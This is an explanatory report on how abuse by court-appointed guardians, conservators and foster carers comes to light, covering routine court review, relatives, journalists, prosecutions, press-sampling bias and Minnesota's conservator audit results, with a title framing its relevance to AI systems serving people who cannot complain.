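# How abuse by guardians and in foster care is detected, and what this implies for AI systems serving people who cannot complain

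## Guardians, foster carers and those meant to watch them

In guardianship, a court gives a person or organisation the power to make decisions for an adult the court has found unable to make them. In foster care, a public agency places a child, usually after abuse or neglect at home, with carers it has approved. Both arrangements are meant to protect people, but they also give the protector great power over someone who may be unable to object. Courts and agencies therefore have a continuing duty to check how guardians and foster carers behave.

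Some guardians steal from the people in their charge or neglect them, and some foster carers harm the children they look after. Courts may discover this from the reports that guardians file, or they may hear of it from a sister, a nurse, a bank clerk or a reporter. How often each happens matters to anyone designing supervision. It now matters for AI systems too, because they serve children and people with dementia, who may be no better able to report harm from a machine than from a guardian. Most of the evidence on guardianship here comes from the United States, where each state has its own guardianship law and courts.

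### What guardians and foster carers may do

Many US states reserve "guardian" for someone who makes decisions about an adult's health care and personal life, and use "conservator" for someone who manages the adult's money and property. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), a review for the US Department of Justice, uses "guardian" for both, which is convenient when the difference does not matter. The adult is called the "person under guardianship", or the "ward" in older documents.

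A court can make a limited order, which leaves the adult some rights, or a full one. Uekert and Van Duizend write in *Adult Guardianships* that a person under a full order loses the right to manage their finances, buy or sell property, make medical decisions, marry, vote and enter contracts. The guardian may be able to sell the person's home and consent to all their medical treatment, and may charge fees, paid from the person's own funds. In return, the law makes the guardian a fiduciary, someone who must act in the other person's interest, avoid conflicts of interest and account for what they do.

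The National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship* summarises a 2014 survey of court practice in which about 75% of guardians were family, friends or acquaintances, though the sample was not representative. Other guardians are professionals, who work for fees, or public guardians, who typically serve people with nobody else to take the role.

A foster carer has much less legal power than a guardian. The agency usually holds custody of the child, and a court oversees the placement. The carer decides about meals, bedtimes and homework, and a 2014 federal law also lets carers approve ordinary activities such as a school trip or a night at a friend's house. Major medical treatment generally needs the consent of the agency, the court or a parent. But the carer controls the child's daily life, including who comes to the door, whether the child can use a phone, and what happens when the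 child misbehaves.

### Why the person in care may not complain

Someone with advanced dementia may not know that money is missing, or may know in the morning and forget by evening. Others understand but stay silent. Teaster and colleagues list the reasons found in research on abused adults: shame, self-blame, and fear of retaliation, of losing still more independence, and of losing the help that the abuser provides. Some victims feel protective of the abuser. A person who needs a guardian's approval for their care, home and spending money takes a risk by complaining about that guardian.

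Isolation makes this worse, and a guardian may be able to decide who visits. Pogach and Wood (2019), in *When the Guardian is An Abuser*, list isolating the person as a sign of abuse and note that a growing number of states have passed laws against it.

People under guardianship also lose legal standing. A person who cannot make a contract will struggle to hire a lawyer, and a complaint is easy to discount when a court has already found the complainant incapable. Even the right to a free lawyer can depend on asking for one. A bill before the Alaska legislature in April 2026 would require a lawyer when a guardianship is being set up only if the person requested one, the court's visitor recommended one or the court decided that the person needed one. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* criticises the bill because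 it would weaken the existing protection.

Foster children face a similar problem. An infant cannot speak, and a six-year-old who has known only violent homes may not know that violence is something to report. Older children may expect not to be believed, or fear that complaining will mean another move, a new school and separation from a brother or sister. A child usually needs an adult to bring a lawsuit for them.

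### Routine review

Routine review is scheduled checking by the court or agency in charge. In guardianship it is mostly paperwork. A guardian with power over property first files an inventory of what the person owns, which gives the court a baseline. The guardian then files accountings of money received and spent, and reports on the person's health and living situation. According to Pogach and Wood, all states have statutes requiring these accountings and reports, annually or at another interval, unless the court directs otherwise. Courts may also require a bond, a form of insurance that can repay the person's losses. A bond doesn't help detect theft, but it may be the only way to recover stolen money.

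Guardians write their own accountings, so an accounting can balance to the cent and still include payments for services that nobody provided. An audit in the strict sense compares the accounting with documents from third parties, such as bank statements, and can catch what a reading of the guardian's own figures will miss. In the 2014 survey, 75% of respondents said that at least some accountings were subject to an audit or a similar evaluation, usually by court staff or judges. The National Council on Disability adds that it is unclear how thorough these audits are, and some may have been no more than a reading.

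Courts differ widely in how they handle the accountings they receive. Uekert (2017), in *Written Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives*, described some courts that do not record whether an accounting has arrived, do not follow up missed deadlines and approve accountings without examining them. (Uekert was then a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports those courts.) In Minnesota, by contrast, conservators had to enter individual transactions in the court's software, and a central team of professional auditors checked the results. Boyko (2018), in *Written Testimony to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging*, reported that Texas, Nevada and New Mexico had to go through their case files to find out which cases were still open and which accountings were missing.

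Courts can also send a visitor, who may be a volunteer or a court employee, to see the person and report back. The visitor may notice bruises, hunger or an unheated room, which financial accounts don't show. Teaster and colleagues found that a few states and a number of localities run visitor programmes, but most do not. This gap already existed in 2006, when the Los Angeles Times' *Guardianships Still Abused, Survey Finds* described a survey in which about 40% of respondents said their jurisdictions had nobody assigned to visit. California employed investigators, but some had fallen months or years behind.

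Guardianship also fits badly into a court's ordinary work. Most lawsuits end when the judge decides them, but appointing a guardian begins a case that may stay open for decades. Teaster and colleagues note that judges in some places have an incentive to close cases quickly. After the appointment, the court may hold no further hearing unless somebody asks for one.

Checks are much more frequent in foster care. Under federal law, caseworkers are expected to see each child every month, mostly where the child lives, whereas many adults under guardianship may go years without meeting an official. A court or review panel must review the child's case at least every six months, and there must be a hearing on the child's long-term future at least every twelve. Licensing staff also inspect the home. In abuse and neglect proceedings, the court appoints someone to speak for the child, often a trained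 volunteer from a Court Appointed Special Advocate programme. Teaster and colleagues point out that adults under guardianship have no equivalent programme. The monthly visits still have limits, since the carer usually knows when the caseworker is coming and may be within earshot.

### Outside channels

An outside channel is any way abuse becomes known other than routine review. The most familiar is relatives and friends, who know what the person under guardianship used to own and how they used to behave. In some states, relatives named in the original petition can get copies of the guardian's reports. But most guardians are relatives, so the family that might report abuse sometimes includes the abuser.

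Care staff see the person's physical condition and mood, and a nursing home's billing staff will notice when the guardian stops paying. Teachers and doctors are in a similar position to care staff when they see foster children. Many of these people are mandated reporters, whom the law requires to report suspected abuse. Employees of a guardianship company or a foster care agency may see its accounts or hear how a colleague talks about a client. Banks see individual transactions, and US banks can file a suspicious activity report, a confidential notice to the Treasury.

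Several public bodies can receive a complaint or come across abuse in their own work. The Department of Justice's *Mistreatment and Abuse by Guardians and Other Fiduciaries* lists, among others:

- Adult Protective Services, the state or local agencies that investigate reports of abuse of vulnerable adults
- long-term care ombudsmen, who take up complaints from nursing homes but need the consent of the resident or an appropriate representative before they investigate
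- the police, and the boards that license professional guardians
- the Social Security Administration's inspector general, where the guardian is also a representative payee, someone who receives and manages another person's benefits.

Journalists can connect complaints that separate offices have handled one at a time, but their access to the files varies by state. Thirteen states generally seal guardianship records, according to a 2016 bar association review that the National Center for State Courts cites.

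These channels often act in sequence, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one. Suppose a daughter tells the court that her mother's savings have vanished, the judge orders an audit, and the auditor finds forged receipts. The court's file will record a successful audit, but the daughter was the first detector, meaning the person whose observation first brought the case to someone able to act.

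### Share of known cases and detection rate

Even if the first detector is correctly identified in every known case, counting these cases doesn't measure how good each channel is at finding abuse. The count gives only the fraction of discovered abuse that came through each channel. A channel's detection rate is the fraction of all abuse that it finds, so calculating it also requires an estimate of how much abuse was never discovered.

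An invented example shows how far the number of known cases can fall below the number of victims. Suppose guardians in some state are abusing 1,000 people. The court examines 10% of files, chosen without regard to suspicion, so it sees the files of 100 victims. It recognises the abuse in half of them, which gives 50 cases. Of the 1,000 victims, 60% have relatives. Those relatives notice something wrong in 30% of these 600 cases (180) and get someone to listen in half of those (90). If the court and the relatives never find the same victim, there are 140 known cases and 860 unknown ones.

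| | Court review | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Victims within reach | 100 | 600 |
| Cases found | 50 | 90 |
| Share of the 140 known cases | 36% | 64% |
| Detection rate among all 1,000 victims | 5% | 9% |
| Cases found among victims within reach | 50% | 15% |

When the court opens a victim's file, it finds the abuse half the time. Its total is low because it leaves 90% of these files unopened. A researcher who had only the 140 known cases would see that 64% came to light through relatives, and might wrongly conclude that reading files is a waste of time. If the court examined every file equally well, it would find 500 victims, and the relatives' share would drop to about 15% even if they did nothing differently (still assuming no overlap).

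The overall numbers also don't show which victims are missed. Relatives find none of the 400 victims who have no relatives. The court, at its 10% rate, finds about 20 of them, and in this example nobody finds the rest. Pogach and Wood list having no local family or friends as a risk factor for abuse by a guardian, so people without relatives may already be at higher risk than average.

Courts often open a file after somebody has complained, so a high rate of findings in such files partly reflects the quality of the complaints. It is weak evidence of what an examiner would find in a file picked at random.

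### The missing totals

Nobody can calculate a real detection rate, because nobody knows the total amount of abuse. Even the number of guardianships is an estimate. The usual figure for the United States is 1.3 million active adult cases, which Uekert gave Congress in 2017 along with an estimate of at least $50 billion in assets under court oversight. The case figure is based on the few states with reasonably reliable records. Those states vary widely, and the National Council on Disability reports Uekert's caution that extrapolating from them to the whole country is difficult.

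Uekert and Van Duizend had earlier estimated that there were 1.5 million open guardianships nationally in 2008. They had usable counts from only Arkansas, Ohio, Vermont and the District of Columbia, which together had 664 cases per 100,000 adults. The individual rates ranged from 362 to 1,440, and applying these to the whole adult population gives about 0.8 million to 3.3 million cases. The 1.5 million also excluded conservatorships, while the later estimate of 1.3 million includes them, as Senators Casey and Braun (2023) noted. The later estimate is smaller even though it covers more kinds of case, which is hard to explain except by the weakness of the data.

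Counting has improved somewhat. Officials from at least 14 states told Teaster and colleagues that their courts could readily produce a total. The National Center for State Courts has a three-year grant to build what its announcement, *NCSC receives grant to expand adult guardianship support*, calls a reliable national estimate.

There is no national count of abuse by guardians. In 2016 the National Center asked states and territories for their caseloads and for the number of conservators who had been removed for cause or charged with a crime. Boyko told the Senate that of the 51 that replied, 39 supplied some caseload data and none could supply everything in the detail requested. None of the state experts Teaster and colleagues consulted could collect figures on confirmed abuse, and the federal database of Adult Protective Services cases could not isolate abuse by guardians. Teaster and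 colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 in 24 cases of elder abuse is reported, but nobody has established whether that ratio holds when the abuser is a guardian.

Foster care is better documented, because states report on the children in their care to a federal database. But agencies can still count abuse there only if someone reported it and an investigator then substantiated it, meaning they found that the evidence supported the report.

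## Case reports: who first noticed abuse by guardians

With no national count of abuse by guardians, much of what legislators and the public know comes from individual cases in the news. In the most systematic attempt to collect these cases, a project of the National Center for State Courts and several partners, researchers at Virginia Tech searched online news media for stories published between July 2015 and December 2016 about the financial exploitation of older adults. Teaster and colleagues report 181 stories, of which only 22 concerned guardians. Another 35 concerned the misuse of a power of attorney, a document in which people choose their own decision-maker without a court. The remaining 124 concerned relatives or carers.

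The 22 stories described 26 perpetrators. Eighteen were guardians from outside the family, six were relatives, and two had only a fiduciary appointment. Most victims were women living in care facilities, and their average age was 82. The stories reported criminal charges in nine cases and convictions in three. Because the search covered only financial exploitation, a guardian who hit someone or left them unwashed would appear only if money was missing too.

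The National Center for State Courts' *Examples of Conservator Exploitation*, published in September 2018, describes nine cases at length. The researchers also interviewed nine reporters and five relatives of victims. Four of the nine cases date from before the search period, because the researchers added older ones to illustrate particular kinds of exploitation. They chose their examples from a set of cases most of which newspapers had already chosen to cover.

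### Who noticed in the nine cases

Eric Watts, a professional conservator in Texas, sold an older woman's property, supposedly to raise cash for her, and kept the proceeds. He also stopped visiting her and paying her nursing home. The home's ombudswoman complained to the state board that certifies guardians, which put Watts on probation and ordered him to pay $17,500 in overdue bills. He didn't pay them, and he lost his licence. His cases then went to his wife, who was also a professional conservator. Relatives complained that she was withholding money and not visiting, and some clients lost Medicaid and Social Security benefits because she had not sent in the forms. The relatives and Adult Protective Services tried to take this to a county judge, but nothing happened. The state later fined her $25,500, or $500 for each of 51 clients.

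In Nebraska, state auditors were the first to notice abuse by a guardian, while checking a benefits programme for improper payments in 2013. They "grew suspicious" of Judith Widener, the guardian of more than 600 people (Nebraska Auditor of Public Accounts, 2013). According to the National Center for State Courts, they also discovered that Widener had not filed annual reports on her clients' money and condition. They alerted the county attorney, who suspended her company's bank accounts and found that she had stolen more than $25,000. Investigators traced at least $600,000 to more than 40 accounts, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Guardianship "scam" prompts call for reform in Nebraska*.

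Routine review most easily catches missing annual reports, since the check requires only a list of due dates. But a judge who handles one file at a time may never learn that the same guardian has 600 other cases. Nebraska responded by creating a public guardian's office, whose staff may take no more than 20 cases each and must visit every client monthly. Flatwater Free Press' *Woman charged with theft remained the court-appointed guardian* reports that the law put no such limits on private guardians, and describes one who kept dozens of clients after prosecutors charged her with theft.

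It is harder to tell who first noticed the thefts by Stephen Grisham, who ran a guardianship company in Minneapolis and stole about $120,000 from clients to pay for his gambling. The National Center for State Courts describes a Department of Veterans Affairs inquiry into one veteran's finances, and then lawyers and employees of the company who confronted Grisham with evidence and turned him in. The Star Tribune's *Minneapolis conservator accused of mishandling vet's finances quits* (1 August 2013) dates the allegations to about a month earlier. Grisham later said that his staff had discovered the theft in June, the Star Tribune reported. If he was right, the employees probably noticed first, though the federal inquiry may have started from something else.

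The courts also trusted Grisham. The Star Tribune's *1-year term for former conservator who stole from vulnerable veterans* (2015) reports that his reputation for integrity made him the usual replacement when other guardians had mishandled a case. Minnesota's central auditors were already working when he was stealing, but the National Center does not credit them with discovering the thefts.

In California, a court appointed one of Thelma Gums's daughters as her conservator, and other relatives were the first to notice that this daughter had signed Gums's house over to herself. They petitioned the court. Gums said that she would never have given the house to one daughter and left out the other two. The court removed the daughter as conservator and returned the house to the estate. The transfer was probably easier to discover because the asset was a house. Unlike bank withdrawals, changes of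 home ownership go into public land records, where a suspicious relative can look them up.

In two cases, newspapers exposed the abuse but may not have been the first to notice it. In one, Paul Kormanik was the guardian of more than 400 people in Ohio when the Columbus Dispatch exposed his thefts from four of them. He pleaded guilty to theft and to tampering with records. Somebody had raised concerns about him with the Ohio Supreme Court as early as 2007. If those concerns were about his conduct as well as his huge caseload, whoever raised them noticed first, but the National Center does not identify that person.

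In Florida, the Palm Beach Post found that money from people under guardianship was going to the household of a probate judge, Martin Collin, through his wife, Elizabeth Savitt, a professional conservator. The chief judge then took Collin off probate work. Clients' families most likely alerted the newspaper, but the published account does not confirm this.

The other three cases are less informative about detection. In Oregon, the relatives of Benjamin Alfano, a veteran with multiple sclerosis, objected after a professional conservator moved him at night to a facility far from them. According to the National Center, the conservator also drained Alfano's funds. A daughter spent everything she had on lawyers but failed to get the conservator replaced, and prosecutors never charged the conservator. In Virginia, Bill Lee told a court that he did not need a conservator, but the judge kept the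 order in place. The conservator, his daughter, was later awaiting trial for embezzlement. In Nevada, Patience Bristol, who worked for a guardianship company, went to prison after stealing more than $200,000 from clients.

| Case | Who first noticed | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watts, Texas | Nursing home ombudswoman | Clear |
| Widener, Nebraska | State auditors checking a benefits programme | Clear |
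| Gums, California | Relatives | Clear |
| Alfano, Oregon | Relatives | Clear, but nobody was charged |
| Grisham, Minnesota | Employees, or the Department of Veterans Affairs | Probably employees |
| Kormanik, Ohio | Unnamed people in 2007, later the Columbus Dispatch | Partly known |
| Savitt, Florida | Palm Beach Post, perhaps after a tip | Partly known |
| Lee, Virginia | Not recorded | Unknown |
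| Bristol, Nevada | Not recorded | Unknown |

Routine review by a court does not appear in the middle column. This is only weak evidence that such review discovers little abuse, because the seven cases with some kind of answer are few and far from a random sample of known cases. Even if they were random, and routine review discovered 25% of known cases, a sample of seven would include none of its discoveries about 13% of the time (0.75 to the seventh power). At 35%, the figure is about 5%. A random seven with no such discoveries would therefore make it unlikely that routine review discovers half of known cases, but would not be enough to distinguish 25% from zero.

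### Ayudando Guardians

The best-documented large case is Ayudando Guardians, a non-profit in Albuquerque that acted as guardian, conservator and representative payee. Its president, Susan Harris, and three others embezzled more than $11 million from nearly 1,000 clients over more than a decade. Several employees who had noticed irregularities in client accounts went to the FBI, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Ayudando Guardians victims get $4.9 million*. They were the first to alert anyone able to act, but an accountant for the firm had realised five years earlier that its owners were using it as a "family ATM". He signed an agreement with the firm's attorney and did not tell the authorities. If the thefts were spread evenly over time, roughly $5 million was stolen in those five years.

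An editorial in the Albuquerque Journal (2021) listed four public bodies that should have been in a position to notice: the courts, a state guardianship agency, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to the 2017 indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico's *New Mexico Guardianship and its Principals Charged with Embezzling Millions of Dollars* (2017), the firm's owners sent Veterans Affairs forged bank statements. They reported a total of $1,906,908 in ten client accounts that held $72,281. They also topped up depleted accounts with money from other clients, so an official who asked about a single account might have found it in order.

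Forgeries like these can defeat even an audit, unless the auditor gets the statements straight from the bank.

### Journalists who read court files

Reporters sometimes look for abuse without waiting for a tip. In 1987 the Associated Press published a series on guardianship that 67 reporters had worked on for a year. They covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia, interviewed judges, lawyers, social workers and people under guardianship, and examined more than 2,200 case files. According to Teaster and colleagues, the reporters found some guardianships that worked well and many abuses, including significant exploitation. Congress held hearings, and all 50 states later changed their laws.

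In 2005, three Los Angeles Times reporters did a similar review of more than 2,400 conservatorship cases in Southern California (Kornicki, 2026, *Broken trust*). They concluded that judges' oversight was erratic and superficial.

In both projects the detectors were journalists, who work outside the court system, but much of their work consisted of reading files that the courts already held. The reporters had no power to demand bank records, but they had time to read and a reason to compare cases. Their success therefore supports giving courts the staff to read their own files at least as much as it supports relying on the press. It doesn't provide a detection rate, because Teaster and colleagues do not report what share of the Associated Press files contained abuse or how the reporters chose them. Reporters can also miss a forged receipt as easily as a clerk can.

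Kornicki, a commentator, summarises a 2026 investigation by Byrhonda Lyons of the news organisation CalMatters into how well California was policing professional guardians. Lyons found a conservator in Ventura County who had hired her own husband as her clients' lawyer and his company to provide their home care. In just six cases the couple took in about $3 million between 2019 and 2025, of which $2.7 million went to the care company. When clients could no longer afford these services, the conservator moved them to cheaper facilities and sold their homes, with the court's approval. Each sale may have looked reasonable to a judge, since the client really had run out of money. Lyons examined where the money had gone, and looked at six clients together.

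### Prosecutions and the Government Accountability Office's cases

Criminal cases rest on stronger proof than news investigations, but public accounts of them often omit how the authorities learned of the abuse. In August 2026 a federal jury convicted Linda Laird, a Maryland woman who had been co-guardian of her grandmother. Laird and her father diverted more than $21,000 in Social Security benefits and took more than $100,000 from the grandmother's bank accounts. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026) lists three bodies that investigated, including a Medicaid fraud unit, but mentions no informant. The grandmother lived in a nursing home, so unpaid bills could plausibly have prompted the investigation, but this is a guess.

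Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Gregory Oveross and his accountant in May 2026 with taking over $6 million from elderly clients. MyNewsLA's *LA Man with Power of Attorney Accused of Stealing $6M from Clients* (2026) reports that the charges came from an investigation of five clients' trusts, estates and conservatorships. Neither man has been proven guilty, and some of the money may never have been under a guardianship.

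Congress has twice asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to investigate abuse by guardians more generally. In 2010 the office identified hundreds of allegations of such abuse in 45 states and the District of Columbia over the previous twenty years. It examined 20 closed cases, in which guardians had stolen or otherwise improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, an average of about eight victims per case and $34,000 per victim. The guardians included lawyers, accountants, a social worker and a taxi driver. In 2016 the office selected eight more closed cases, all of which had ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or administrative liability.

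The office warned against reading the allegations as evidence that abuse was widespread, and its 2016 report concluded that the extent of abuse was unknown. The National Council on Disability, whose comments Teaster and colleagues quote, agreed that nobody could generalise from the cases but thought it would also be a mistake to assume that the office had found only the outliers. Both points are fair, because the office chose cases that had ended in a proven outcome, and abuse is easiest to prove where there are financial records. That selection leaves out guardians who were never caught and probably much neglect. Teaster and colleagues' summaries of the 28 cases also do not record who first noticed the abuse.

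### How newspapers select their cases

The press cases overrepresent guardians from outside the family. Only six of the 26 perpetrators in the Virginia Tech search were relatives, although family, friends and acquaintances made up about 75% of guardians in the 2014 survey. Guardians from outside the family were about nine times as likely to appear in the press cases (18 perpetrators from a quarter of guardians, against six from the other three-quarters). This figure is rough, partly because the survey counts friends along with family.

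Some of this difference may be real, because a professional with 400 clients has far more chances to steal than a son with one parent. But newspapers also have reasons to prefer cases involving professionals. The National Center for State Courts suggests that these cases get more coverage because they usually involve several victims and a large total loss. The Fund for Investigative Journalism's tip sheet for reporters, *How to report on guardianship and conservatorship*, warns that "it is easy to get distracted by family disputes" and recommends looking for larger patterns. It also says that relatives are far more likely than strangers to exploit an older person financially, so a reporter who follows its advice will pass over many cases of the most common kind. Celebrities' families are an exception, as the coverage of Britney Spears's conservatorship showed.

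Court decisions show the opposite pattern from press reports. Teaster and colleagues reviewed summaries of 1,385 published decisions from 2015 to 2021 and found 114 that concerned alleged misconduct in a guardianship. The guardians were mainly family members. Apart from two cases that courts dismissed on appeal, only one of the 91 cases without criminal charges involved a private professional guardian. These decisions are also a skewed sample, since appeals cost money and most cases never reach one. The large difference between the two samples is a good reason not to treat either as representative of guardianship.

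For the question of who notices, the bias works in a particular direction. Suppose a court reads an accounting, finds $8,000 missing, orders the guardian to repay it and appoints someone else. No one goes to prison, the family may be satisfied, and no reporter hears about it. There is some evidence that quiet endings are common. In the 2014 survey, two-thirds of respondents said that their court had acted against at least one guardian for serious misconduct or failure in the previous three years, and only 7% of those cases led to a conviction. (The survey does not establish how the courts learned of the misconduct, so relatives may have reported much of it.)

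An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose courts find 600 cases through routine review, and another 400 are found through outside channels. Newspapers cover 2% of the courts' cases, because most end quietly, and 20% of the others, because an angry daughter or a dismissed employee has called them. That produces 12 stories about the courts' cases and 80 about the others. A researcher who counted these stories would conclude that outside channels account for 87% of discoveries, when the true share is 40%.

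Newspapers report their own discoveries more reliably than anyone else's. When the Palm Beach Post investigates a guardian, it prints the result, and a search of news media will find it, but a theft stopped by a bank clerk's report may never make the news. Relying on news searches therefore inflates the share of cases that journalists seem to discover, and may hide the people who tipped them off.

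Relatives are overrepresented in these reports for a similar reason. The National Center found that families hurt by exploitation often organised and campaigned for reform, and campaigners talk to reporters. Someone under guardianship with no family has nobody to do this. When such a person's losses did come to light, the guardian tended to have hundreds of clients, as Widener did, which attracted attention that no single client could have.

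For these reasons, press cases don't show that abuse "usually" surfaces outside court review. The National Center for State Courts' *Detecting Exploitation by Conservators* (2018) makes a weaker claim, that "courts alone cannot fully detect" exploitation by conservators. A few well-documented failures are enough to establish this, even if they aren't a representative sample.

### Money gone before anyone could act

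The National Center for State Courts also reports that, in many of the cases from the interviews and stories, the guardian had plundered the estate before anyone detected the problem or before authorities with the power to intervene heard of it. Relatives sued with their own money, and by then there was usually little left to recover. The guardian could pay for a defence out of the estate, so the lawsuit used up what the relatives were trying to save.

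Press coverage exaggerates this as well, because a theft stopped at $300 does not make the news. "Often" is therefore safe for cases that reach the press, but less so for abuse in general. Still, the individual histories show two separate delays, one before anyone notices the abuse and another, possibly longer, before someone with authority acts. One clear case is enough to show that each can happen. People had raised concerns about Kormanik in 2007, and the Dispatch story that the National Center cites appeared in November 2015. Ayudando's accountant knew for five years before his colleagues went to the FBI. In Texas, even Adult Protective Services could not get a judge to respond. Better detection would have done little for these victims unless it also got the evidence to somebody willing and able to freeze an account.

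How much victims recover depends heavily on what the guardian took. Thelma Gums's house still existed, and a court could order its return. Ayudando's owners had spent their clients' money on cruises, cars and homes with little or no equity, and the sale of forfeited assets yielded $138,767. In 2025, eight years after the arrests, the government secured another $4.9 million for the 969 victims, who still had less than half of what they had lost. The $4.9 million came from an insurer, under a policy the firm held only because the Social Security Administration required it.

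## What audits of guardianship files find

Audit results are better evidence than press cases of how much courts find for themselves, because auditors also examine files that nobody has complained about. In Minnesota a central team has audited conservators' accounts since 2012, and it regularly finds money that a conservator cannot properly explain.

### How Minnesota audits its conservators

In 2005 a Minnesota county discovered that a professional conservator had exploited her clients, and removed her from its cases. She continued to exploit people in two other counties, whose courts did not know about this. In 2010 prosecutors charged her with stealing $68,000 from ten people. In *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, from late 2016, Boyko, who then managed the audits, traces the state's system to this scandal. One county built an online accounting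 program, and from 2011 the state required every conservator to use it. A better program replaced it in 2014.

Boyko, Holt and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring*, describe the process:

1. Within 60 days of appointment, the conservator files an inventory.
2. The conservator enters every item of income and spending online, and submits the account once a year.
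3. The software checks the account for warning flags and sends it either to the auditors or to staff who make a shorter check.
4. If the account goes to audit, the conservator must supply bank statements, cancelled cheques, invoices and receipts. An auditor reconciles them with the account and considers whether the spending suited the person's circumstances.
5. The auditor rates the account and sends a report to the court and the conservator.

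Under current Minnesota Judicial Branch rules, the team audits every conservator's first annual account, whatever its size. It audits later accounts above $10,000 at regular intervals, while a separate unit checks smaller later accounts. The team also audits any account that judges or court staff refer to it, and it takes these first.

Boyko gave the Senate the ratings for January to October 2016:

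| Level | What the auditor found | Share of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No problems | 17% |
| 2 | Minor errors, such as spending in the wrong category | 48% |
| 3 | Several errors, such as missing income, but no sign of loss or misuse | 23% |
| 4 | "Concern of loss": possible losses, loans from the person's money, improper spending or mixed funds | 12% |

In 2017 the team added a fifth level for conservators who do not produce their documents.

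### What the auditors found

Some of the level 4 findings are hard to explain innocently. Money belonging to an elderly man with a brain injury, who lived in a nursing home, was spent on nail salons and women's clothes. Another nursing home resident, who had no driving licence, had apparently bought a Ford F150 truck with expensive accessories. Other conservators billed professional rates for repairs by unqualified relatives, or sold the person's property to family for less than it was worth. Auditors also found forgeries, including an invoice for a prepaid burial account that did not exist. Conservators sometimes repaid money as soon as they received the letter announcing an audit.

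Auditors raised a concern, by giving a level 4, in somewhere between one account in twelve and one in seven, depending on the source and date. In about 2015, the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Minnesota's Conservator Auditing Program Earns National Award Recognition* put the share at nearly 14% of the cases audited under the programme. In late 2016, the Branch's *Minnesota's Conservator Auditing Program Highlighted During United States Senate Hearing* gave nearly 12%, which matches Boyko's testimony. But Boyko and colleagues found only about 8% in two sets of audits, one of 1,302 from the first 17 months of the new software and one of 680 from November 2016 to October 2017. The new fifth level may explain part of the low figure for the later set, since auditors had previously considered a conservator's failure to respond when giving a level 4, but it cannot explain the low figure for the earlier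 set.

These percentages don't measure how many conservators steal. A son who borrows $500 from his mother's account and repays it would count, and so might a son who buys her a reasonable but expensive chair without asking the court. Including referrals raises the percentages, because court staff refer accounts that already worry them. Including first accounts may lower them, if some conservators start stealing only in later years. Boyko's figures don't separate scheduled audits from referrals, so they don't show how often an auditor was the first to detect a problem.

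Even so, this is strong evidence for keeping official review. Minnesota's auditors look at every new conservator's account at least once, including the accounts of people with no relatives to notice a theft.

Audits miss some problems. The Star Tribune reviewed more than 100 conservatorships with level 4 audits, plus some others that were especially contentious, and warned that a clean audit does not always mean a conservatorship is going smoothly. In one of the contentious cases, auditors found only minor issues in the finances of Patricia Heinrich, whose five children were fighting over her estate of more than a million dollars. An audit can show that a payment was made and perhaps that it was reasonable, but it is a poor way to learn whether someone is lonely or frightened. It is also not known how many forged receipts the auditors accepted.

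The other limit is staff time. Audits took eight hours on average, from one hour for a tidy account to more than 40 for a complicated one. In 2015 about 135 new audits arrived each month, and the team could finish 100. Conservators filed 5,575 accounts that year, covering $909 million in assets. At eight hours each, auditing all of them annually would take about 25 full-time auditors, if each worked 1,800 hours a year. The state had seven full-time and three part-time auditors in 2016. Even at $100,000 a year each, 25 auditors would cost less than 0.3% of the $909 million.

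### What courts did with the findings

An auditor can only recommend that a conservator repay money or lose the job. The National Center for State Courts and its partners followed 139 adult conservatorships in which auditors had raised a concern of loss between June 2012 and November 2015. They classified a case as exploitation if prosecutors filed charges, a judge found that money had been lost or ordered repayment, or the conservator repaid money with or without a hearing. By this definition, 31 of the 139 cases (22%) were exploitation. One professional conservator was convicted under the state's law against financial exploitation.

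| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Met the definition of exploitation | 31 |
| Person died, and the court closed the case without finding a loss | 22 |
| Person was alive, but the court never scheduled a hearing | 11 |
| Other cases that did not meet the definition | 75 |
| Total | 139 |

Some of the 108 cases outside the definition were surely false alarms. The National Center accepts that honest mistakes and poor records can explain a level 4 rating. But in 33 of the 108, the person died or the court never held a hearing, so the outcome is almost no evidence of whether the auditor was right. Among the 106 cases outside this group of 33, 29% met the definition. If the 33 had met it at the same rate, there would have been about ten more cases of exploitation.

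The results also depended on the judge. Sixty-one judges handled these cases, an average of just over two each in three and a half years. Only two of Minnesota's 87 counties have judges or referees who specialise in this work, so most judges elsewhere were handling an unfamiliar kind of case alongside criminal trials and divorces. Boyko and colleagues found from interviews that judges often felt unsure what they were allowed to do. Judges made little use of the auditors' letters early on, although the auditors noticed that this improved. Courts were already supposed to hold a hearing when the auditors recommended one, under the state's procedures, which makes the 11 cases without a hearing harder to excuse.

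People under guardianship are often old or ill, as the 22 deaths show, so a delay of a few months can decide whether they ever get their money back. Repaying the estate after death may help the heirs, but it can't pay for a better nursing home. Minnesota's auditors had completed their work in these cases.

If 8% to 14% of audits raise a concern, and 22% of those concerns end in a finding of exploitation as the National Center defined it, then about 2% to 3% of audits lead to a confirmed case. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the periods don't match exactly and the audited accounts are not a random sample. The National Center points out that counting convictions instead would make exploitation look almost non-existent. It attributes the low number of convictions partly to a reluctance to charge conservators, many of whom are relatives.

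The confirmed cases were also very different from those in the press. The victims' own children were the most common exploiters, followed by brothers and sisters. About half of the 31 victims were under 65, whereas the average age of victims in the Virginia Tech news search was 82. One professional was responsible for four of the cases. Audits seem to find thefts by family members that reporters don't cover, including thefts from younger adults with disabilities.

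### Courts that do not audit

The National Center for State Courts reports that few American courts have specialised examiners or auditors, and that the staff who check accounts may have little training in accounting. In Texas, only ten of the 254 counties have the specialised probate courts that must employ investigators and auditors.

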